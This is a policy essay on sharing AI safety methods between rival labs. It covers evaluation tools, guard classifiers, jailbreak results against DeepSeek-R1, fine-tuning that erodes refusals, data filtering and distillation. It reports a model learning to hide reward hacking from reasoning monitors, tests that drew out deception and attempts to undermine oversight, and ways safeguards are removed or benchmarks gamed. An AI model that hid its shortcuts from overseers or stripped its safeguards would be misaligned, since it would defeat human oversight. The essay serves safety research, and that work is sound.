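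Evaluations are harder to classify. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to bring out its best performance, and the techniques that do this in a test will also improve the model's performance in a product. A well-known example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made models better at many tasks. Some developers later added it to the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Tests for biased answers do not raise this problem. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against cooperating on evaluations altogether.

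The ratings rest on argument, since nobody measured how much a rival gained from a shared protocol or a joint test, and the paper does not weigh the benefits of cooperation. The reasoning is persuasive for protocols, from which a rival could gain almost nothing. It is less persuasive for evaluations, where "minimal to moderate" covers both a bias test and a way to draw out a model's full hacking ability. The paper does not rate training methods like RLHF, which would do most to make a rival's open-weight models safer.

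### Disclosures that carry little capability

Some lessons about training can help a rival's safety work without making its models noticeably better. Google published one such lesson with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, in the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers read these for signs of trouble, including reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied its penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

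The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

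In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts. Google does not use the run in any product, and the effect may differ in larger runs, but avoiding the mistake requires almost nothing of a developer.

A Chinese laboratory that reads this account learns not to apply such penalties to a model's reasoning. Its engineers will then have a better chance of noticing when a model cheats, though its models will not get better at mathematics. A developer that wanted to hide misconduct could apply the penalty on purpose, but would gain little beyond what it could get by keeping the reasoning private.

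Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is another low-risk disclosure, because it describes only how a model should behave. The training procedure, which DeepSeek reports using, was more useful to a competitor. Anthropic has released the constitution under an open licence, so a rival may copy or rewrite it, but nothing obliges the rival to train a model on it.

### Deciding what to publish

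Before publishing a safety method, a laboratory can measure much of its effect on capability by training the same model with and without it, then running safety and capability tests on both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did. The tests should include people's preferences between answers, since exam scores alone might have missed much of what RLHF contributed. They should also include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because a competitor selling a product is unlikely to keep a method that blocks them.

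If the method does raise capability, the next step is to estimate how much time it would save the rival. If the rival's researchers have already published something similar, secrecy gains nothing. Otherwise, the time saved has to be compared with the lead. If the lead is about three months, as in Raschka's count, sharing a method that saved the rival a month would be a large concession, but sharing one that saved a few days would not. These estimates will be rough, as the RLHF dispute showed. A laboratory that cannot make one could use the method in its own models first and publish a few months later, which would delay safety improvements in the rival's models but preserve part of the lead.

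Developers can often publish part of their work. Google could explain what went wrong in a small run without revealing how it trained Argon. A company can describe the level of biological skill at which it would restrict a model, but keep secret the test questions and the prompts that draw out the model's best performance. Those details need protection even when they would not improve a rival's models, because they could help someone build a weapon.

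The hardest case is a training method that makes models both much safer and much more useful. A rival would adopt it without persuasion, but perhaps only for the usefulness, as DeepSeek's account of constitutional AI suggests. The argument for publishing is strongest if the same step produces both gains, so that a developer cannot get one without the other. If the safety depends on a separate set of principles or examples, the rival can leave them out, and the sender should expect some competitors to do so.

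## Open-source safety tests and guard classifiers in a rival's hands

A rival that adopts a training method can leave out the part that makes models safer. This is harder to do with safety tests and guard classifiers, which are built solely for safety and come as working software. But a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, and a guard classifier protects only the services that run it.

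### How an evaluation framework works

Without a shared framework, each laboratory writes its own code for questioning a model and marking its answers, and small differences in that code can change the scores. *Inspect*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, standardises this work. A developer supplies a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of prompts, each with the right answer or marking instructions. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model, and the scorer checks that answer against the right answer or the instructions. Inspect records each run in a log.

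The documentation gives a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and has the model criticise its own work. A second model then marks the result, because the answer is free text. Anyone who doubts the score can read the individual answers in the log.

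Inspect can run the same task on almost any model, whether it is a paid service from a large American company or a set of weights on a developer's own machines. A Chinese laboratory can therefore test an unreleased model without sending anything abroad. The UK AI Security Institute also supplies over 200 ready-made evaluations.

Singapore's Project Moonshot, which dates from 2024, is aimed more at companies that build products on a language model. It combines red-teaming with fixed sets of questions that test the quality and safety of answers. For red-teaming, a tester or an automated attack module sends hostile prompts to one or more models and compares the replies.

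Fixed questions can miss behaviour that emerges only over a long conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test models for deception, flattery of the user, cooperation with harmful requests and similar tendencies. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. A model called the auditor then plays the user and makes up the replies from any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. In its first release, Petri was used to test 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, and it drew out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

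Models are getting better at recognising tests, which is a problem for Petri too. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore rewrites implausible scenarios and adds a classifier that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47 percent. One drawback was that some models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the temptations had become too subtle for them to notice.

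Petri's scores are better for comparing models than for judging one alone. Anthropic notes that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's score for generally "concerning" behaviour almost perfectly separated ordinary models from copies with their refusals removed. A developer could therefore use Petri to check whether a new version is worse than the last one, but a rule such as "no release above 0.2" would mean little unless everyone used the same scenarios. Even then, results can vary with the background material the auditor receives, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found.

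The auditor's ability also limits what Petri can find. A Chinese laboratory without access to the best American models would have to use one of its own, but leading open-weight models are only months behind, so this is a modest handicap. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will regard the results as neutral. That may make Petri more acceptable to Anthropic's competitors, including Chinese ones.

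### How a guard classifier works

Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first widely used open guard classifiers, in December 2023. It reads a written list of forbidden categories, followed by the conversation to check. Meta fine-tuned it from a small Llama model to reply "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to name the category. The operator can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score and block everything above a chosen threshold.

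OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, depends more heavily on the written policy. The operator can supply any set of rules, and the model reasons about each case before labelling it. The operator controls strictness mainly through the wording of the rules, and can change what the filter blocks by editing them, without retraining the model. This makes the tool easy to adapt to another country's law or censorship. It is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

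Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter that seems accurate can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9 percent, are harmful.

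Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones. If it then caught 80 percent of harmful requests and flagged 0.1 percent of harmless ones, about 44 percent of flagged requests would be harmful, but 20 harmful requests would get through instead of 5. A company that earns its money from ordinary users will be tempted to set the threshold high, and the software doesn't prevent it from doing so.

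A second check is often the better solution. Suppose a slower, more careful model with the same error rates as the first filter reviews the 1,094 flagged requests. It flags about 90 of the 95 harmful requests and only about 10 of the harmless ones, so about 90 percent of what the system blocks is harmful. The operator needs the slower model for only about 1 request in 100. In practice the gain would be smaller, because if one filter wrongly flags a harmless request, another is likely to do the same.

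### DeepSeek's filter and its published tests

DeepSeek built a two-step system of this kind for R1, which it released in January 2025. In September 2025, *Nature* published the paper on the model, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a detailed safety report in the supplement. The longer version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the filter's instructions.

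DeepSeek's system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If a word matches, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek's V3 model along with eleven written rules on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and medical advice. V3 identifies any rule that the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to withdraw the answer. The design resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, although DeepSeek described its version first. Because DeepSeek used its own general model rather than Llama Guard, this is evidence that the idea is in use in China, but not that an American tool is.

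To measure the effect, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. In a second test, DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232 to the questions.

| System | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreak | Refusals under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
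| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The filter made R1 about as safe as Claude on the ordinary questions, but largely by refusing to answer, while Claude usually gave a safe answer. The filter was R1's only real protection against the jailbreak prompts. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to most of them, and anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a similar filter, but it cannot make them do so.

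The test probably overstates how well the filter catches attacks. DeepSeek made the attacks by joining a jailbreak to an existing question, so the keywords were usually still there to match. An attacker who rephrased the question might never trigger the second step. The test also used only questions on risky subjects, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic, which is required for the calculation above.

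DeepSeek also reported scores on six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a set of attacks that Anthropic had collected. It took four of the scores from HELM, a Stanford website that publishes independent tests of models, and ran the other two tests itself. R1 scored 35 out of 100 on HarmBench without the filter and 89.3 with it. The lower score is less serious than it looks because many of the failures concerned copyright, such as reproducing song lyrics. With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0 over the six benchmarks, slightly above Claude's 94.6.

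Developers can also use a classifier to train the model itself. DeepSeek labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores in R1's reinforcement learning. A laboratory without such labels could use an open guard classifier as the source of reward instead. Any safety gained this way would be in the weights, so every downloaded copy would have it. Reward hacking limits how long a developer can train this way. DeepSeek saw signs of it and used reward models of this kind in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

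### Other Chinese bodies that use Western tests

The clearest use of Inspect in China is at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from American, Chinese and French companies. It used the Chinese framework OpenCompass for most tests of general ability, and Inspect for tests in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. Inspect ran each attempt in its own isolated container. The agent tests measured ability at programming contests and everyday research tasks, and the laboratory combined them with separate tests of danger in seven areas, from hacking to self-replication.

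In an update of that report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. They measured hacking ability with CyBench, an American set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They also used their own PACEbench, which they expanded to 32 simulated environments.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, regularly does something similar. Its *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the first report from a platform that tracks models from 15 developers. Several of the platform's benchmarks are Western, including WMDP for knowledge relevant to weapons, StrongReject for resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, and MASK for honesty. On StrongReject, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia AI is probably using the tests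 to learn something, since it published a result so favourable to American companies.

American testers use the same tools on Chinese models. When the US government's CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the agentic tasks using the basic agent from Inspect, which Shanghai AI Laboratory had also used. It also checked that it had set the model up correctly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of graduate-level science questions. When both sides use the same software, they can more easily trace a disagreement about a score to its cause, such as a different time limit or prompt.

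Chinese groups also publish work that American developers could use. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 percent of their fine-tuning data was flawed, which is a useful warning for any company that buys training data. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of tests for severe risks, and Alibaba has released the guard classifier Qwen3Guard. It is less clear how much American companies use any of this.

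### From a download to a delayed release

A recipient can download a safety test, run it, report the result, and finally let a bad result delay a release. Downloads are the weakest evidence of safety because download counts don't show who used the software or for what. There is good evidence that Chinese organizations run tests and report the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran Inspect and published the scores, Concordia ran Western benchmarks and published the results, and DeepSeek reported results on six.

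The evidence that the tests delayed a release is much weaker. DeepSeek copied the HELM scores in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so that comparison could not have affected the launch, though the company may have run other tests earlier. Publishing the tests did not lead to a robust successor either. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found the safeguards built into DeepSeek's V4-Pro very easy to bypass.

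Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and its rule for the red zone calls for halting development or deployment until the risk is lower. No model reached the red zone in July 2025, so the rule has not led to a halt. The laboratory also cannot hold back the release of models it tests from other developers, such as Alibaba and OpenAI.

The Chinese government could give such results more weight. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and put nine at medium risk and two at high risk. But it kept most of the detailed results anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter. For the 2026 round, the institute invited companies to register and promised certificates. A certificate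 could matter to customers, but it is voluntary, so companies can release a model without one. The newsletter also cites Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, who explains that China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

American companies have not settled this either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of the leading Western companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. It also criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause.

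Adoption tends to stop at reporting because running Inspect takes only some computing time and a good score helps to sell the product, while delaying a launch loses market share. Inspect also produces only a score, and someone still has to decide in advance which score stops a launch. A sender who wants more than reports would do better to share, instead of another benchmark, a worked example of such a decision, with the threshold, the person responsible and what happened when a model failed.

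### Training to the test

Once a safety score matters, developers have a reason to raise it without making the model safer. The crudest way is to train on the published questions, which can also happen by accident when the questions end up in text collected from the internet. A subtler way is to train on similar questions until the model handles that style of request and no other. Whether or not DeepSeek trained R1 in either way, its results show that a model can score well on one kind of request and badly on another. R1 scored 97.5 out of 100 on a simple set of harmful requests but failed on most of DeepSeek's own jailbreak prompts.

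Scoring rules can be exploited too. DeepSeek counted automatic refusals as safe on the benchmarks it compared. That is reasonable for dangerous requests, but a system that refused everything would get a perfect score under this rule. XSTest, one of the six benchmarks, guards against this by including harmless prompts.

The usual remedy is to keep some questions secret. A framework like Inspect suits this because the software can be public while each tester keeps its own dataset private. An American and a Chinese institute could agree on the solver and the scorer, write separate private questions, and compare only the scores. If a model did far better on the public questions than on both private sets, its developer had probably trained it for the public test. Petri is another partial remedy because its auditor generates a new conversation each time, although a developer could still train a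 model against Petri's seed instructions and judge.

### When a test helps to build the danger

Refusal tests and ability tests carry different risks. A refusal test contains dangerous questions but no answers, so a reader learns little from it. An ability test must include a way to recognise success, which reinforcement learning also requires.

A hacking test is most useful as training material for a model that can already pass some of it. DeepSeek's account of training R1 explains why. For each question, the model produced 16 answers and a program gave each a reward. The training then reinforced each answer in proportion to its advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. The same method could be applied to a hacking exercise instead of a mathematics question, with a reward of 1 for finding the flag and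 0 otherwise. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing.

This risk is real but easy to overstate for a program as strong as China's. In Concordia's data, the best CyBench score rose from 25 to 40 in a year, but models improved at programming generally over the same period, so the rise isn't evidence that anyone trained on the test. The test's few dozen exercises are also very little training data, and many more from human contests are available online. A state that wants a hacking model can also write its own exercises. A public test probably helps a small group more, because it saves the expert labour of designing exercises and checking solutions.

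Biological, chemical and nuclear tests deserve more caution because expert knowledge in these fields is scarcer. WMDP's designers therefore asked about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous, and removed sensitive material before publication. As a result, a high score shows less about whether a model could help to make a weapon. More realistic tests require information that governments keep secret, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on them could leak it to the other side.

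## Open-weight models as a way to pass on safety training

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the effects of its safety training, but not a separate guard classifier. Releasing an open-weight model could therefore be another way to make a rival's systems safer. If an American company released one capable enough, Chinese developers might build on it instead of training their own, and would inherit its safety training. This depends on those developers choosing the model and on the safety training remaining effective after they modify it.

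Developers who download a model usually fine-tune it for their own language, industry or product, and most do not want to remove its safeguards. The most relevant tests for sharing with a rival are therefore those that check whether safeguards survive ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning. Tests of deliberate removal matter more for judging what criminals could do with a copy.

The safety measures a recipient inherits also depend on when the developer applied them. In pre-training, a developer can leave out dangerous material or add text that describes good behaviour. Refusals come later, from post-training. Companies often release both a base version of a model, from before post-training, and a finished assistant. A recipient who starts from the base version gets the effects of the pre-training data choices but no trained refusals.

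### How refusals wear off

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed early on that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two finished assistants, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted those with the worst grade. *NeST* (2026) reports a similar comparison for ten newer models that developers had adapted for particular subjects or languages. It used jailbreaks, so its rates of harmful answers start much higher.

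| Model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | General instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Ten adapted models (average) | Various | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Phi-4-mini (one of the ten) | Chinese reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% |

The last row is closest to the proposal. Jailbreaks of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, succeeded more than twice as often after it was adapted for work in Chinese. A careful recipient can limit the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into GPT-3.5's training data, the rate of harmful answers still rose far above its starting level, but to 19.7 percent instead of 31.8.

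*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama had no safety training, but when the researchers made it begin with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. It had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words.

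The researchers compared the finished and base models at each token position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)). Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the finished model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models make the same prediction. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. RLHF encourages this pattern because the developer scores only the model's own answers. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer during training, so training doesn't correct its behaviour there. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the same opening tokens most, which helps explain why a small amount of it is enough to undo refusals.

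Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a model's answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The models became harder to trick past their opening words, but this test did not involve retraining them.

Not every adaptation weakens safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited models that others had published. Eight other versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on the paper's safety scale than Meta's finished assistant. One of the eight was Meta's own base model, which had never had the assistant's safety training. Excluding the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. An adaptation for Russian scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's assistant, and adaptations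 of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that the effects of safety training in agents lasted through later training for helpfulness.

Because results vary this much, a recipient has to test each new version. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety document that covers only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to run new tests and then update or replace the document. The original developer could also offer a repair, though the recipient would still have to install it. Han and Takahashi extracted a small update from the finished Llama assistant and added it to the other versions without retraining them. This raised those versions' safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than they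 had lost, with little effect on general ability.

None of this stops someone who wants to remove the refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with special defences. Every one could be made to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability, and early checks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. One defence reduced the harm from ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. That modest reduction is still useful if the recipient wants to keep the safeguards.

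### Dangerous knowledge the model never had

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that post-trained models quickly return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training when someone trains them in the opposite direction. If so, safeguards learned in pre-training should last longer than those added in post-training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning information related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. This strict filter removed about 8 percent of the documents. A milder version sent some of the suspect documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less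 than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. On the harder form of the biology test, which hides the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly defeated the post-training safeguards used for comparison. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

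The filter does not help if the model gets the information from another source. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a post-training safeguard stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were both retrained and given the information.

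Resistance measured in steps can also sound more impressive than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. In their own experiments, which removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models, the cost of restoring the lost ability rose with model size but was still only about $80 at 3 billion parameters. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may be an artefact of how the models' weights are scaled.

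Researchers are looking for stronger versions of data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model at regular intervals to predict such text badly. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. But undoing the safeguard still took only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pre-training.

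These costs would not stop any government, and a government that wanted a biological weapon would have its own biologists. The filter is valuable because it makes the rival's models less useful to a private person with little skill and no suitable data, which both states want. The recipient could easily reverse the filter but has little reason to, so a filtered model is still worth sharing.

### Good behaviour learned before post-training

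Developers can also add text to the pre-training data. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

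A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent. Adding synthetic articles and stories about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1 percent of the training data, lowered it to 9 percent. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no such documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

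The difference lasted through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the model trained on the added documents 9 percent. Another 728 million tokens of harmless training, on Python code and multiple-choice questions, left these rates about the same. The model trained on the added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on tests of general ability. The models were too weak to act as agents, so the results cover only their answers to written questions.

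*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a much more fragile effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The model assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of principles or maximise profit. The researchers first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90 percent of new cases where the two conflicted. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, that figure fell to 13 percent.

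The two results are compatible. Tice and colleagues used later training that had nothing to do with an AI's loyalties, while Baines and colleagues included examples that contradicted the earlier training. Early training seems to set a default that lasts until someone trains against it. A rival developer teaching the model its own preferences would probably use far more than 2 percent of the training examples to do so.

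Fine-tuning can also contradict a model's safety training by accident. Flawed data, such as bad medical advice, can make the model misbehave in unrelated areas. Tice and colleagues found that the documents they added gave no meaningful protection against this.

### Why a safe model need not share its maker's goals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge. Its refusals can weaken on many subjects at once, and training on something unrelated may be enough to cause this. Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves a gap in the model's knowledge that lasts until someone supplies the missing material. But the gap covers only what the filter removed, and much harmful behaviour, such as lying to an operator about a failed software test, requires no special knowledge.

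Neither safeguard therefore shows what a model would do when it has a choice. This is especially clear in the charter experiment, where the model usually chose profit after the conflicting examples, yet in conversation knew and endorsed the charter about as well as before. A government that released a model and later questioned a foreign adaptation of it might get all the right answers from a system that no longer acted on them. Better evidence would come from testing what the model does over long tasks where it could gain by breaking the rules.

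### Who builds on whom

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese developers often built on American models. Meta's Llama was among the best open-weight families, and many Chinese groups adapted it by training it further on Chinese text. Others, such as the Beijing company 01.AI with its Yi models, used only Llama's architecture and trained the weights themselves, so their models inherited none of Meta's safety training.

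In January 2025, DeepSeek still used Llama as the starting point for two of the six smaller models it distilled from R1. The 8-billion-parameter model was built on Meta's base version, which had no trained refusals to pass on. RealSafe-R1 later retrained this distilled model, among others, to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, was better suited to the proposal. The larger of its two models has 117 billion parameters, and the licence allows anyone to modify and sell them. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the pre-training data and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. It did not publish base versions, so everyone who builds on gpt-oss starts from weights with both safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI also retrained a copy for misuse to see how dangerous others could make it, and judged that the copy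 stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

By then the direction of adoption was changing. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. The next month AI Singapore, a national program that had built its South-East Asian language models on Llama and Google's Gemma, released a version based on Qwen. Some alignment researchers have also used Chinese models. The largest model in the charter experiment was GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

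American and Chinese small models are more evenly matched when compared by derivatives, the adapted versions that people publish. Han and Takahashi ranked models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face by number of derivatives and focused on four, which had about 2,700 between them. Two were American, from Meta and Google, and two were Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B and a model that DeepSeek had made from an earlier Qwen. The count does not record where the people who adapted them live. Among the strongest open-weight models, China leads on Raschka's index.

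### Which programs would start from a foreign model

A leading national program is unlikely to build on a rival's open-weight model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba can all train their own base models, and an American open-weight model would be weaker than their best. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss, so it cannot just be an adaptation of it. Starting from a foreign model also means accepting its design, training data and release dates, and a program might fear hidden triggers in the weights. DeepSeek did publish Llama-based models, but they were side products of R1.

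Smaller programs have more reason to build on a released model. A university, a start-up, or a ministry that wants an assistant in its own language may be able to afford fine-tuning but not pre-training. In China, such developers can now choose from strong domestic models, so an American release would probably influence them less than it would have in 2023. Such a release could matter more in countries without a leading laboratory, where American and Chinese models compete for the same users.

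Safety training also passes in the other direction. An American company that builds on Kimi or Qwen starts with the safety training that Moonshot or Alibaba gave the model, including any gaps. Better methods at those laboratories would therefore make some American products safer too, which is a reason to share methods with them directly.

A laboratory can keep its own base model and still benefit from the safety training in someone else's. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small model with safety built into its pre-training to correct an ordinary model's answers token by token. Later training on mathematics raised the corrected model's rate of harmful answers by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model given only safety post-training. The corrected model also kept much more general ability than the small teacher had, with an average score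 of 48 percent against 27. The method also worked on larger models from another family. It requires the teacher's probabilities for each token, which open weights provide.

Training documents are even easier to share. Tice and colleagues published theirs and found that a developer does not need to use them from the start. A post-trained model chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time when half a billion tokens of the documents were added at the very end of base training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were used throughout pre-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting partway through can work best, in its case after 20 or 60 percent of pre-training. A Chinese laboratory could read the documents, rewrite any it disliked and add them to its next base model, although Tice and colleagues tested them only in English.

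## What a model learns about safety from another model's outputs

A laboratory can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model without access to that model's weights. US agencies say that Chinese companies have done this with American models since at least late 2024, so some effects of American post-training have probably already reached China. Whether the Chinese models also learned safe behavior depends largely on the prompts the companies used to collect the answers.

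### How distillation works

The student's developer sends the teacher a list of prompts, perhaps tens of thousands of programming tasks. It discards answers that are wrong or badly formatted and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigned to that token. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. After enough examples, the student answers similar prompts much as the teacher would.

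Someone who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show how likely the teacher was to write something else, which the text alone doesn't show. A paid service usually provides only text, or at most a few of the probabilities, so a rival using one has to work mainly from text.

A student can pick up the teacher's tone from almost any set of answers, including how readily it expresses uncertainty. But refusals appear only when a prompt calls for one. A list of programming tasks contains no requests for help making nerve agents, so the student gets no examples of the teacher declining them. If a few refusals do appear, a developer who wants a model that programs well has reason to discard them as failed answers.

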